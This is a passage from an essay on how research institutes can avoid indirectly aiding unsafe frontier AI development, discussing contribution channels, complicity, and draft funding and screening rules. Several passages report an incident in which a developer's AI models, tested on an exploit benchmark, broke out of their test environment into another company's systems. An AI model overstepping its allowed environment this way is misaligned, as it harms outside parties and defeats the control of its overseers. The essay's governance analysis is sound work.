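# How a research institution can avoid contributing indirectly to unsafe AI development, and why the rules are hard to enforce

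## How research institutions contribute to AI development without building it

Frontier developers are the small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, that train the most capable general AI systems of their time. Much AI research happens elsewhere, in universities, non-profit institutes and government-funded laboratories. These institutions seldom train large models, but frontier developers can use the papers they write, the software they release and the tests they build, and they hire people the institutions have educated.

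Some leaders of research institutions believe that frontier developers are doing unsafe AI development, meaning work that makes general AI systems more capable without adequate means of controlling them. If these leaders are right, their own institutions may be helping. An indirect contribution is help that reaches such a developer through something an institution shares, funds or trains, without the institution doing the development itself. A non-contribution rule is an institution's binding commitment not to give such help, with a stated scope and procedure. Few institutions have adopted one for AI, and the first difficulty in writing one is tracing how the help reaches developers.

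### Six channels

The Ostrand Institute, an invented example, studies how to make AI systems reliable. It employs 60 researchers on an annual budget of 12 million euros and owns a cluster of 256 graphics processors. It has never trained a large model and does not plan to.

A research institution contributes most obviously through the ideas it publishes. Ostrand publishes a method for detecting when a language model is likely to be wrong, intended to warn users. An engineer at a frontier developer reads the paper and uses the same signal to choose training examples for the next model, which then learns more from the same data. A real and much larger case is the Chinchilla paper on how to scale up language models. In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues say they think it may have increased the number of groups able to build powerful models, though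 they do not measure the effect. Publication can help developers in this way because they can read in an afternoon a result that might have taken them months to find.

Releasing code and tools saves other developers time because they don't have to rebuild the method from its description. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), which describes a freely released language model, argues that the risk of releasing it was acceptable because the model would probably add little to capability research. It also cautions that this argument depends on the circumstances of that release.

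Research institutions also contribute data and benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so a developer can train a model to score higher on it. Even a benchmark built to reveal a danger may end up in a company's development process. Dawn Song, a professor at Berkeley who is also a vice president at Meta, cites the benchmark ExploitGym as evidence that AI agents can now exploit real software vulnerabilities. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, OpenAI was running the same benchmark internally when its models broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This shows how easily an evaluation project's work can become part of a frontier developer's own tests, though it doesn't make ExploitGym a bad benchmark. Sometimes the work is done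 under contract, as when the research institute Epoch AI produced FrontierMath problems under an agreement with OpenAI.

Lending computing time is a less visible contribution. Ostrand's processors are idle for ten hours a night, or 76,800 processor-hours in a 30-day month. The institute lends this time to a former student's start-up, which compares twenty training methods on small models and sells the best one to a frontier developer. Ostrand's cluster therefore helped determine how the developer would train its model, even though the cluster could not have trained that model itself.

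Researchers know things that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed. If three of Ostrand's eight new doctoral graduates each year join a frontier developer, they take that knowledge with them. Senior staff also move to developers. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* (2025), Joe Carlsmith explains why he left a philanthropic funder's research team after almost seven years to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude. He takes seriously the objection that Anthropic already absorbs too much of the safety field's talent, and accepts that he is adding to the problem.

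The last channel is money or reputation. Ostrand pays a developer for access to its models, and its pension fund may hold the developer's shares. Its reputation can matter more than either. Carlsmith worries that a safety researcher who joins a company signals more approval of it than he feels, and an institute that puts its name on a company's safety report runs the same risk. Commercial incentives make this worse. *When is AI safety research harmful* points out that a house-cleaning robot that occasionally kills infants is not profitable. Safety research that removes the visible failures also removes the company's commercial reason to wait, even if a larger and less visible danger remains.

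### What counts as a contribution

Ostrand's warning light has dual use, meaning that the same result serves both its intended purpose and a harmful one. So much AI research has dual use that an institution learns very little from the label. It needs to know how much harm the result could do.

Safety research can contribute to AI development through its capability externalities, the increases in general AI capability that it causes as a side effect. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) illustrates this with two models that both do better than a model A on a safety measure. Model B is otherwise no more capable than A, while Model C does better because it is more capable at everything. Both look like safety progress to someone who reads only the safety score. In one of the paper's examples, a researcher can make a model more truthful by making it more accurate, which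 is ordinary capability work, or by making it more honest about what it believes and how sure it is, which adds less to general capability.

The problem is common in practice. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) computed a general capability score for a few dozen language models and checked how closely various safety benchmarks correlated with it. MT-Bench, which tests how well a chat model's answers match human preferences, had a correlation of 78.7 percent with general capability, while the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. The study covered models from 2024 and earlier, and a correlation across models cannot prove that any given project made a model more capable. But it is good evidence against trusting the word "safety" in a project's title. Some researchers acknowledge this problem in their own work. *The Expertise Problem*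 (2022), a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback, includes a warning that better methods of this kind may speed up dangerous capabilities.

Even a real capability externality may change little if someone else was about to cause the same increase. The counterfactual effect of an act is the difference between what happens and what would have happened without it. Suppose Ostrand's method cuts a developer's training costs by 5 percent, and another group would have published the same method six months later. The counterfactual effect is then a 5 percent saving for only six months. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the paper, so the six months is an estimate, usually made by people who want to publish.

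### Two reasons to refuse

The first reason is that the institute's help brings dangerous systems sooner and leaves less time to learn how to control them. Wasil and colleagues add that open release helps the least careful groups most. Even if nine in ten groups are careful, the careless tenth may be the most likely to scale up and deploy a powerful system, and a public paper reaches them too. Having more groups near the front also puts more pressure on each of them to cut corners. An institute that withholds a result can still publish it later, but it can't undo a publication.

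This argument for refusing depends on its empirical premises. Hendrycks and Mazeika want safety researchers to avoid capability externalities, but they hold that greater capability can help safety as well as harm it. Someone who expects control methods to keep pace with capability has little reason to refuse on this basis.

The other reason is complicity, the view that it is wrong to take part in the dangerous work whether or not one's part makes a difference. *George the Chemist* (Talanker, 2021) discusses a famous example that the philosopher Bernard Williams gave in 1973. A senior colleague offers George a place in a research programme on chemical and biological weapons. Both men oppose the programme, but the colleague urges George to keep quiet about that and take the job, because otherwise it will go to someone more eager. Under utilitarianism, the view that only results count, George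 should probably accept. Williams used the case to argue against that view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) explains that much of his work concerns how moral theory can avoid cutting people off from their deepest values. George's own reluctance to make weapons still matters, even if the next candidate is eager to make them.

Without a limit, complicity would extend to everyone. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) applies Luciano Floridi's idea of distributed moral responsibility to researchers who build AI agents for hacking. Under this idea, every actor who is causally relevant to an outcome is by default fully responsible for it, whatever they intended. Read strictly, this would include whoever taught the developer's engineers linear algebra. But the default can be overridden, and the paper finds only a weak basis for blaming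 people for results they could not reasonably have foreseen despite proper care. This leaves institutions responsible for help whose harmful use they could have foreseen and prevented. Under that standard, the more carefully Ostrand screens its projects, the more harmful uses it foresees, and the less it can plead ignorance afterwards.

### Objections

Ostrand's researchers will say that someone else would do the work anyway. This challenges the first reason by claiming that the counterfactual effect is zero. Usually the effect is small but not zero, because someone else would tend to do the work later, and the institute hopes to preserve time. The objection also gives some support to abstention. Hendrycks and Mazeika observe that general capability research is far from neglected, so the world loses little when a safety group leaves it to others. The objection has almost no force against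 the complicity argument, because George's case already assumes that someone is ready to replace him. An institute may not have anything like George's integrity, but it does have a charter, donors who gave money for a stated purpose, and staff with consciences.

A small share of a very large harm can still be large, contrary to the related complaint that one institute's contribution is negligible. Suppose that Ostrand's entire output brings a dangerous system forward by one day, and that each day of preparation lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by one in 100,000. With eight billion people alive, that day is worth 80,000 lives in expectation. Both inputs are invented, but even a hundredth of the result would be 800 lives. By the same reasoning, publishing Ostrand's safety results would do more good than harm if they reduced the risk by as much as two days of preparation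 would. The size of the share hardly matters to complicity on Floridi's account, because responsibility does not shrink as the number of contributors grows. People who think that blame should be proportional to contribution will find this the least convincing part of his view.

The third objection is that abstaining leaves the field to those who are less careful. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) explains the reasoning behind this objection and argues against it. Two rivals each decide whether to race towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. If both hold back, each scores 3. If both race, each scores 2. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Only the order of these numbers matters. Racing scores higher whatever the rival does, so both race and each ends up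 with 2 instead of 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that this model ignores how much racing raises the risk for everyone, including the winner, and ignores that a rival's choice can be influenced.

Ostrand, however, supplies the rivals rather than competing with them. Its open publications help careful and careless developers alike, so the objection gives it no reason to publish. The case for selective help, such as sending its best people to the most careful developer, is stronger. Carlsmith makes that case for working at Anthropic himself. He thinks the world would be worse without Anthropic, though he also thinks the technology such companies are building has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future. He acknowledges that the comparison is uncertain and that he expects to hold shares in the company, so his judgment deserves some caution. Hendrycks and Mazeika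 are unpersuaded by teams that want to race ahead because their motives are the purest. They doubt that anyone can reliably keep a large lead over the whole field, and they think the same resources might reduce risk more if spent on safety research.

All of that concerns the first reason. Someone worried about complicity can accept that the careful developer is better than its rivals and still decline to join. Carlsmith would not decline on those grounds, because he thinks it can be right to work inside an organisation that does harm overall if one's own work there does good.

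The most serious objection is that abstention cuts safety researchers off from the systems they need to study. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum disagree with this objection but state it fairly. Findings from weak systems may not carry over to strong ones, and strong systems may themselves become useful as safety researchers. A similar dispute exists over research on whether AI systems could be conscious. Thomas Metzinger has called for a global moratorium on that research because it might help create systems that can suffer. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) replies that companies pursuing greater capabilities may create conscious systems by accident, and that refraining from the research would then fail to prevent this and leave everyone less able to recognise it.

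Much safety research doesn't need the largest models, which partly answers the objection. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) gives the example of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and describes universities as well suited to it. Hendrycks and Mazeika add that safety researchers can let others advance capabilities and then study the results. But that works only if developers grant access, and they may well ask for something in return. The objection therefore seriously weakens the first reason wherever a question can be studied only on a frontier system. The second reason still holds, but an institute that acts on it may miss the chance to help detect a danger. A sensible rule would allow studies that require frontier systems, subject to conditions, because a ban on all contact with frontier developers would give up too much.

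### The pressure in July 2026

These arguments became more urgent in July 2026, when 1,171 employees of frontier developers, a number that later passed 1,200, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It states that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities may then accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. It adds that each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow that acceleration", and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to pace the acceleration. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both responded favourably. OpenAI had disclosed the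 escape of its test models the week before.

The signatories did not ask for a pause, and they disagree among themselves. The Decoder quotes one Google employee who thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but who signed because they prefer a planned approach to a panicked one. Employees also have an interest in believing that their company cannot stop alone. Still, people with inside knowledge said publicly that competition keeps their employers from slowing down, so an institute that supplies those employers can no longer assume they will wait until the work is safe.

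Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* gives the companies' reason for not slowing down alone, which is that their competitors might move ahead. Ostrand can't give the same reason, because it sells no models and has no lead to lose. If it holds back a paper or declines a contract, it loses citations, grants and perhaps a few researchers.

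## Writing the rule: what it forbids and how far it reaches

Suppose Ostrand's director accepts those losses and writes a rule: "Ostrand will not contribute to unsafe AI development." A month later the former student's start-up asks to use the cluster's idle nights again. The rule doesn't settle whether Ostrand may agree, because it leaves four decisions unmade.

One choice is which activities the rule forbids. The director was thinking of research projects, and lending processors isn't research. Another is the trigger, the link between act and harm that makes the rule apply. Nobody at Ostrand intends to help a frontier developer, but anyone who reads the start-up's business plan can foresee that the start-up will sell its best training method to one. A third is how far down the chain the rule reaches. The developer is two steps from Ostrand, with the start-up in between, and the director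 set no limit on how many steps count. Finally, a rule can list partners the institute won't work with on any project, though this one lists nobody.

Most institutions that have made these decisions were thinking about weapons. Many German universities have civil clauses, which *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (2025) describes as voluntary commitments to work only for civilian and peaceful goals. An AI institute in Iceland has published a text detailed enough to analyze.

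### The Icelandic policy, clause by clause

The Icelandic Institute for Intelligent Machines (IIIM) is a non-profit at Reykjavik University that tries to bring academic results into industry faster. It announced an ethics policy in August 2015 with the support of its whole staff and board. The current version, IIIM's *A Civilian A.I. Policy*, dates from April 2025 and has a revised preamble but nearly the same operative clauses. IIIM's director, Kristinn Thórisson, explained his reasons for the policy to Allan (2015), in *Master and Servant*. The institute depends on public money, and he saw no reason to spend it on technologies whose main purpose is to kill. He also wanted to counterbalance a field that he thought was funded mostly by the military. He was not worried about AI escaping human control, and compared the AI of the day to a power tool.

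Clause 1 states an aim, the betterment of humankind, and forbids nothing. Under Clause 2, IIIM will not undertake any project "intended to" injure people or cause them severe distress, invade their privacy or violate their human rights, serve unlawful activities, or commit or prepare for violence or war. The list is broad, but it applies only to a project's intended purpose, and the clause does not specify whose intention counts. If a customer orders a face-recognition program to spy on its staff, and IIIM's engineers believe they are building a door lock, only the customer intends to invade anyone's privacy.

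Clause 2.1 partly fixes this. It bars IIIM from taking part in a project, alone or with others, if there is "any reasonable evidence" of the forbidden activities. An e-mail in which the customer explains the spying would be enough. But clause 2 defines those activities by their intention, so evidence of likely but unintended misuse probably would not be enough.

In a web summary a few days after the announcement, IIIM (2015) described the trigger differently, presenting the policy as barring work whose results have the "potential to harm" citizens. The two wordings lead to different decisions about a project Allan mentions, in which IIIM was then developing software for the mobile devices of Icelandic police patrols. Nothing in the interview suggests that anyone meant the software to invade privacy, so it passes clause 2. But almost any software for police patrols has some potential to invade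 privacy, so the summary's wording would have required IIIM to drop the project.

Clause 2.2 bars military funding, which it defines as funds "explicitly intended for furthering a military agenda" or for preparing or committing an act of war. The test is what the money is for, not who provides it, so a defence ministry's grant for hospital scheduling might pass, while a civilian agency's grant for an attack drone would not. The version IIIM (2015) first printed in its newsletter lacked a comma before "explicitly", so the phrase seemed to describe the groups receiving the money. With the comma, it can describe the money itself.

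The word "explicitly" also lets a funder easily avoid the clause by leaving the purpose unstated. *The implicated scientist* (Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, 2026) discusses an analysis of US Defense Department grant calls from 2007 to 2023, in which Widder and colleagues concluded that the label "basic research" gives scientists a moral shelter while still enlisting them in a military agenda. Some of the calls stated the agenda openly, for example by favouring proposals that would train students for the defence workforce. IIIM could refuse a grant under such a call, but it is much less clear that it could do so if the department deleted only that criterion.

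Clause 2.3 covers partners in two sentences that conflict. The first excludes any organisation that military funds explicitly sponsor, in whole or in part, or that military authorities control. The second, which IIIM calls the 5-15 rule, is softer. It excludes a civilian institution with a history of military projects only if military funds sponsored 15 percent or more of its projects over the past five years. The first sentence therefore excludes a university with a single army grant, while the second allows it. It is sensible to read the second sentence as an exception for civilian institutions, but in its press release IIIM (2015) described a stance against any organisation "even partially funded by military in the last five years", with no exception.

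### Fifteen percent of what?

An invented partner, Tarn Polytechnic, has run 40 projects in the past five years. If the military funded six of them, its share is 15 percent, and IIIM must turn Tarn away. If the military funded five, its share is 12.5 percent, and IIIM may work with Tarn. Now suppose the military funded only one project, but that project takes 60 percent of Tarn's research budget. It still counts as one project in 40, or 2.5 percent, so IIIM may work with Tarn even though the military provides most of its research budget.

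Tarn can also get under the limit without giving up any military money. With six military projects out of 40, it can register one more civilian project, a student workshop that costs 500 euros, and its share falls from 15 percent to 14.6 percent. Small partners, by contrast, can be excluded over a single grant. A laboratory with six projects is out if it accepted one army grant in the period, because one in six is 16.7 percent, but a laboratory with seven projects could accept the same grant and stay in.

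Counting money instead of projects would catch the 60 percent project and stop the workshop trick from working. It would also require accounts that a partner may refuse to show, while a list of projects is often public. IIIM could exclude a partner that reaches 15 percent on either measure, but someone would still have to do the counting. Thórisson wrote in the 2015 newsletter that the details of execution "remain to be fleshed out", and the 2025 clauses still don't assign anyone to collect a partner's project list.

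These are drafting faults. The test is still useful because it gives a definite answer that the partner can check and dispute, and its five-year window lets a partner become eligible again after it stops taking military money.

### Replacing "military" with "frontier AI"

The Icelandic policy does not restrict AI capability as such. Under its clauses IIIM could help a frontier developer train its next model, provided that the purpose was civilian and the developer's military share was low enough. Ostrand would have to change the terms. A direct substitution would look like this:

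> Ostrand will not undertake any project intended to make general AI systems more capable without adequate means of controlling them. It will not accept funding from frontier developers. It will not collaborate with any organisation if 15 percent or more of that organisation's projects over the past five years contributed to unsafe AI development.

Every new term is harder to apply than "military". A company can become a frontier developer, or stop being one, because of what its rivals release, while an army remains an army regardless of what other armies do. Ostrand could set a threshold of, say, 10^26 FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. But a company that reached the same capability with a better method and 4 × 10^25 operations would fall outside the rule, and Ostrand couldn't check the figure if the company kept it secret.

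A list of names is easier to use. Future of Life Institute's *Finances* includes one in its policy on donations. The institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, accepts nothing from "Big Tech" or from companies seeking to build artificial general intelligence. It names Anthropic and SpaceXAI and adds "any other AI company". The names settle the obvious cases and the general words cover companies founded later, but someone still has to decide which companies count as Big Tech.

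The phrase "more capable" is hard to apply because many safety scores rise with general capability, as Ren and colleagues found. A reviewer who took it literally would stop much of Ostrand's safety research, while a loose reading would let through anything with "safety" in the title.

The hardest term to apply is "adequate means of controlling them". A frontier developer is unlikely to agree that its work is unsafe, whereas a defence ministry will readily agree that it is military, and Ostrand can't investigate the company's safety each time a researcher proposes a project. It could instead presume that all work on the general capabilities of a listed developer's models is unsafe until an outside body named in the rule finds otherwise. This is crude, and unfair to a developer that does have its systems under control, but a project officer can apply it quickly without being an expert on every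 company.

The 15 percent test fails after the substitution. A large technology company might have 200 research projects, one of which trains a frontier model and uses most of the computing budget. That project would be only 0.5 percent of the company's projects. Such a case was rare at Tarn Polytechnic but is ordinary in this industry, so Ostrand is better off with the list.

### How far down the chain

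A rule against working with frontier AI developers excludes many more partners if it also covers the developers' suppliers. Daily Bruin's *UCLA’s AI company ties come with responsibility. Researchers must reckon with that* (2026) mentions a $125 million semiconductor hub that UCLA's engineering school runs with Applied Materials, Broadcom, GlobalFoundries, Meta and Synopsys. If the rule covered only developers, it would exclude just Meta, the one frontier developer among the five. Extending it to suppliers would leave the school with few large chip companies to work with.

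Checking every recipient also quickly becomes impossible. If Ostrand gives a tool to ten groups, and each recipient passes it to ten more, there are 100 recipients at the second step and 1,000 at the third. One way to avoid the checking is to require each recipient to pass the duty on. IIIM's newsletter also presented the CADIA clause, a paragraph that anyone can add to a software licence to forbid military use. The restriction applies to every copy of the code but doesn't cover ideas, because copyright in a program doesn't stop an engineer from reading how a method works and writing a new program.

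An exclusion rule can be hard to keep in force when it might cover the largest companies, as happened with Norway's sovereign wealth fund. An independent council recommended which companies the fund should drop on ethical grounds until parliament suspended the process for a review in November 2025. The finance minister warned that the guidelines could force the fund to exclude companies such as Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon (ECO, *Noruega relaxa regras de investimento do fundo soberano*, 2025). The seven most valuable companies made up 16 percent of the fund's shareholdings (HotNews.ro, *Mutare șoc a Norvegiei, care suspendă regulile de investiții etice*). American anger over the fund's recent sale of its shares in the machinery maker Caterpillar may also have played a part, though the government denied being worried about upsetting the United States. A year later the minister was still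 saying that it is difficult to tell civil from military products (MyJoyOnline, *Norway's wealth fund set to overhaul ethical rules after US scrutiny*).

The review may loosen more than the part of the rules that caused the trouble. According to Dagens PS's *Förslaget*, the expert group recommended letting the fund invest even in nuclear weapons. The government has not decided yet, and its proposals are expected in spring 2027, according to MyJoyOnline. The case concerns investment, not research, and the fund is far too large to be typical. Still, Alphabet and Meta would be among the first names on Ostrand's list, and a pension fund that tracks a share index probably holds both. Before it votes, Ostrand's board should apply the draft to its largest partner and largest holding. If the members already know they would make an exception, they should write it into the rule.

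### Money in and money out

Rules about funding are the easiest to find in practice. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI agents, takes no funding from AI companies and accepts no donations made or directed by frontier company employees. It was previously open to gifts from individual employees who weren't senior decision-makers, as long as those gifts stayed below half of its funding, according to the forum post *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*. METR publicly states that it accepts large amounts of free model use from the companies. A rule that bars "funding" should therefore state whether it means only cash.

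The Future of Life Institute goes further and refuses government money too. It can afford to because part of a large gift in 2021 serves as an endowment. In 2025 the institute spent $46.2 million, more than half of it on grants, while doing little fundraising. A laboratory with a payroll and no endowment may not be able to copy the policy.

These two rules protect the independence of the organisations that adopted them, but they do much less to prevent indirect contribution, because they restrict what an institute receives from a developer rather than what it gives to one. Ostrand could refuse all developer money and still give a developer its best training method for free. It could also accept a developer's money for work that helps nobody build anything. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* describes a pool of more than $10 million for independent safety research, which Anthropic, Google,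 Microsoft and OpenAI support alongside several philanthropic donors. A ban based on the funder would rule out those grants whatever the project. Such a ban has some merit, since companies tend to pay for research they can use, but the source of the money is only a rough sign of who benefits.

The money an institution spends gets less attention than the money it receives. *UC jumps into AI with systemwide OpenAI deal as faculty urge caution* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the University of California agreed in November 2026 to pay OpenAI $1.2 million a year for ChatGPT and coding tools on its ten campuses. That same week, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face, and the university's regents voted to ask the state for $200 million for an institute whose work would include testing advanced models for safety. If the institute is created, the university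 might have to judge the products of a company it pays.

The payment hardly matters as revenue. The Daily Bruin, citing Bloomberg, puts OpenAI's projected 2026 revenue at $50 billion. The university's $1.2 million is 0.0024 percent of that, or about 13 minutes of revenue. A hundred universities paying the same amount would account for 0.24 percent. Other university systems pay more. *University of Colorado delaying ChatGPT student access after pushback* (Denver7) puts Colorado's contract at roughly $2 million a year, and *How Cal State Became Ground Zero for the Fight over AI* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) puts the California State University deal at $17 million.

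A purchase can give a developer more than money. Mills Rodrigo quotes Cal State planning documents, which a former student obtained through a public records request, that describe training and apprenticeships at technology companies as a "pipeline of AI-skilled graduates". A large public university also makes a company look more respectable by choosing it, which may be worth more to OpenAI than 13 minutes of sales. Users supply data too. The University of California's chief information officer says the contract prevents OpenAI from using its users' data to improve products, whereas companies use much of the data from free accounts. So if Ostrand cancelled its subscription and its researchers quietly switched to free accounts, OpenAI would lose a little money and gain their data. A ban on purchases therefore needs a matching rule on free use, or it may increase the institution's contribution.

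Most of the campus opposition has been on other grounds, chiefly teaching, cost and the lack of consultation. The Dutch academics who signed *Stop the Uncritical Adoption of AI Technologies in Academia* (2025) want universities to reconsider direct financial relationships with AI companies and to resist AI in the software they use, from Microsoft to OpenAI to Apple. Even so, their letter is about learning and academic integrity, not loss of control over AI. Some of these opponents would probably support a non-contribution rule, but they would judge its exceptions differently.

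### Intended, foreseeable or any use

The choice of trigger affects the rule's strictness more than any other choice. An intended-use rule, like IIIM's clause 2, forbids an act only if someone means it to serve unsafe AI development. A foreseeable-use rule forbids an act if a competent person would expect it to serve that purpose at the time of the decision. An any-use rule forbids an act if a developer uses the result at all. Since nobody can know in advance whether a developer will use a result, Ostrand could comply with an any-use rule only by refusing everything a developer might use.

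| Ostrand's act | Intended-use rule | Foreseeable-use rule | Any-use rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing the method that detects a model's likely errors | Permits | Depends on whether a reviewer expects developers to train with it | Forbids |
| Lending idle processors to the start-up | Permits, if Ostrand only wants to help a former student | Forbids, because the business plan names the buyers | Forbids |
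| Training eight doctoral students a year | Permits | Forbids if read literally, since about three will join a developer | Forbids |
| Buying access to a developer's model | Permits | Forbids if read literally, since the developer will spend the money on development | Forbids |

The intended-use rule takes little work to apply, because the evidence is usually in the project proposal. But it permits everything in the table. It would also change almost nothing at Ostrand, because the staff there weren't trying to speed up unsafe AI.

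A foreseeable-use rule can distinguish the loan to the start-up from an ordinary subscription only if it includes a size threshold. Without one, it would also forbid teaching and everyday purchases. The rule also has to avoid penalising an institute for careful screening. Drafters can do this by basing the test on what a competent outsider would have foreseen. Ostrand then gains nothing by choosing not to investigate, and an unusually thorough review doesn't raise the standard it has to meet.

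Under the any-use rule, Ostrand would have to stop publishing openly, since developers can read whatever it publishes. Sending papers to selected readers would help only if none of them ever passed a result on. Its researchers would also have to stop reviewing developers' papers, because a good review improves the paper. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia estimate that big technology companies account for around a quarter of publications at academic AI conferences, so a researcher who reviews eight papers a year would on average get two from those companies. Many conferences hide authors' names from reviewers, so the researcher often couldn't tell which two to refuse and would have to refuse all eight.

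The doctoral programme would close as well, because Ostrand can't know at admission which three of its eight students will join a developer. A promise never to join one would be hard to enforce and strange to demand of a 23-year-old. Ostrand would stop buying developers' models. It would also have to refuse free access if it reported any findings back, which would end most independent testing of frontier systems. It would give up cloud services from Google, itself a frontier developer, and from any other provider that passes its earnings on to one. Ostrand could manage without the cloud for a while on its own 256 processors, but their manufacturer probably sells to frontier developers, so even replacing a broken one would be a problem if the rule reached two steps.

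A closed group could still do research on these terms if it owned its machines, published nothing and kept its staff for life. It would look more like a weapons laboratory than a university, and no outsider could check its results. A department might also choose topics that developers have no use for, but it could only guess which those are. For example, number theorists long thought their subject had no practical use, but it is now used to protect bank transfers.

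Someone convinced by the complicity argument might fairly answer that a principle can be true even if it is hard to follow. But even Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, who urge researchers to refuse military money, add "when possible". They recognise that junior researchers and foreign students often have less freedom to refuse than tenured professors. Where refusal is impossible, they recommend that researchers examine closely what their own work contributes. They also raise the possibility of collective sabotage, though an institution is unlikely to include that in its rules. Among other alternatives, they suggest partnering with companies that have an ethical mission. Ostrand would need to be careful with that advice, because several frontier developers describe themselves this way.

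The any-use standard can work for a single channel. The Future of Life Institute's ban on company donations, for example, applies whatever the gift's purpose. An institute can therefore have an absolute rule about money and a more flexible one about papers.

### A middle rule

A defensible rule for Ostrand would combine these strengths:

1. Ostrand will not carry out, publish, fund or lend resources to work that a competent reviewer outside the project would expect to make general AI systems substantially more capable. The board may make an exception if the work is necessary for controlling such systems, and must record its reasons.
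2. Clause 1 covers use by anyone who receives the work directly from Ostrand. It covers later users if the recipient has announced that it will pass the work on, or if Ostrand has good reason to expect this.
3. Ostrand keeps a public list of frontier developers and reviews it every year. It accepts no money from them. It may accept access to their systems for safety studies if it discloses the value of that access and remains free to publish the findings.
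4. Ostrand may buy a listed developer's products if no adequate alternative exists and if the contract keeps its data out of training and its name out of advertising. Total spending on them stays below 0.5 percent of the annual budget. Staff do not use free accounts for Ostrand's work.
5. The rule does not restrict where students and former staff may work.

The start-up doesn't get its idle nights, because its business plan triggers clause 2. Subscriptions for all 60 researchers at 30 euros a month would cost 21,600 euros a year, well below the limit of 60,000. The ban on developers' money would cover a grant from the AI Safety Fund, or at least the part that comes from them. Ostrand might regret that, and could reasonably draft clause 3 differently if philanthropic donors paid for the larger share.

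Clause 5 deliberately leaves graduates free to work for developers, although three graduates a year may carry more useful knowledge to a developer than any paper does. Some of them will work on safety there, and an institute that tried to control its students' careers would soon have fewer good students.

The word "substantially" in clause 1 will cause the most arguments. Ostrand's error-detection method might save a developer 5 percent of its training costs, and two honest reviewers could disagree about whether that is substantial. IIIM's test uses a specific figure, 15 percent. Ostrand could choose one too, such as a 2 percent saving in training costs, but a reviewer would then have to estimate the saving before anyone has done the research.

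## Screening a project before it begins

Before a project begins, a reviewer can make a reasoned guess about the saving it might produce, record the basis for that guess and correct it as results come in. Biologists have worked this way for years. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* lists US policies from 2012, 2014 and 2017 for overseeing risky life-science research, including one written for research institutions. Ostrand can borrow the procedure. The researcher describes the project, a project officer quickly clears the harmless proposals, and a board weighs the rest. The board approves a project, attaches conditions or refuses it, and reviews its decision if the results give it reason to.

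### What biology offers

In July 2026, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced older, less strict policies. It starts from the premise that the benefits of some research do not outweigh its risks, and that nobody should do such research anywhere. It bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which Clemson University's *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) summarises as work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as spreading more easily or resisting treatment.

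In a July 28 notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH, the main US funder of medical research, said that agencies had 90 days to set up a single independent review body and 120 days to publish guidance. Work that might fall under the ban had to stay paused in the meantime. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) gives mid-November 2026 as the new system's planned start and reports that infectious-disease experts fear the restrictions will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

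The government enforces most of this through its grants. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), as of May 2025 no overarching federal law backed laboratory safety with penalties, and federal policy generally did not cover privately funded research. Ostrand can't fine anyone, but it has similar power over its own staff because it pays their salaries and owns the cluster.

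A funder's checklist is easier to copy than a government policy. *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity and Biosafety Risks*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), sets out three steps for reviewing a proposal before paying for it. The first is a rapid screen, in which the funder checks whether the work involves a pathogen that could cause an epidemic, a change that could make an agent far more harmful, or an agent whose risk is unknown. If any of these apply, the funder assesses the proposal's risks, benefits and safer alternatives in detail. If the funder still wants to go ahead, the last step is to reduce the remaining risk.

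The analogy with biology fails at the rapid screen. A biology reviewer can compare a proposal with a list of known dangerous pathogens, but AI has no such list, because the same training method can produce a spam filter or a frontier model. This difference has narrowed. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that the new US policy moves away from a limited list of pathogens and towards the possible consequences of the research. Still, almost everyone agrees that a more contagious virus is a bad outcome, whereas most AI researchers are trying to achieve the outcome Ostrand wants to avoid, which is greater general capability.

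NTI's process also doesn't cover the kind of work Ostrand does. The first question in its rapid screen is whether the research takes place entirely on computers. If so, the funder must turn to other guidelines, because NTI is still developing its own for such work. Every project at Ostrand would leave the process at that question. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the US policy, which doesn't fill the gap either, alludes to the risks of AI in biology without banning the use of AI in hazardous projects. Ostrand can copy the order of NTI's steps, but it has to write the questions itself.

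### The researcher's statement

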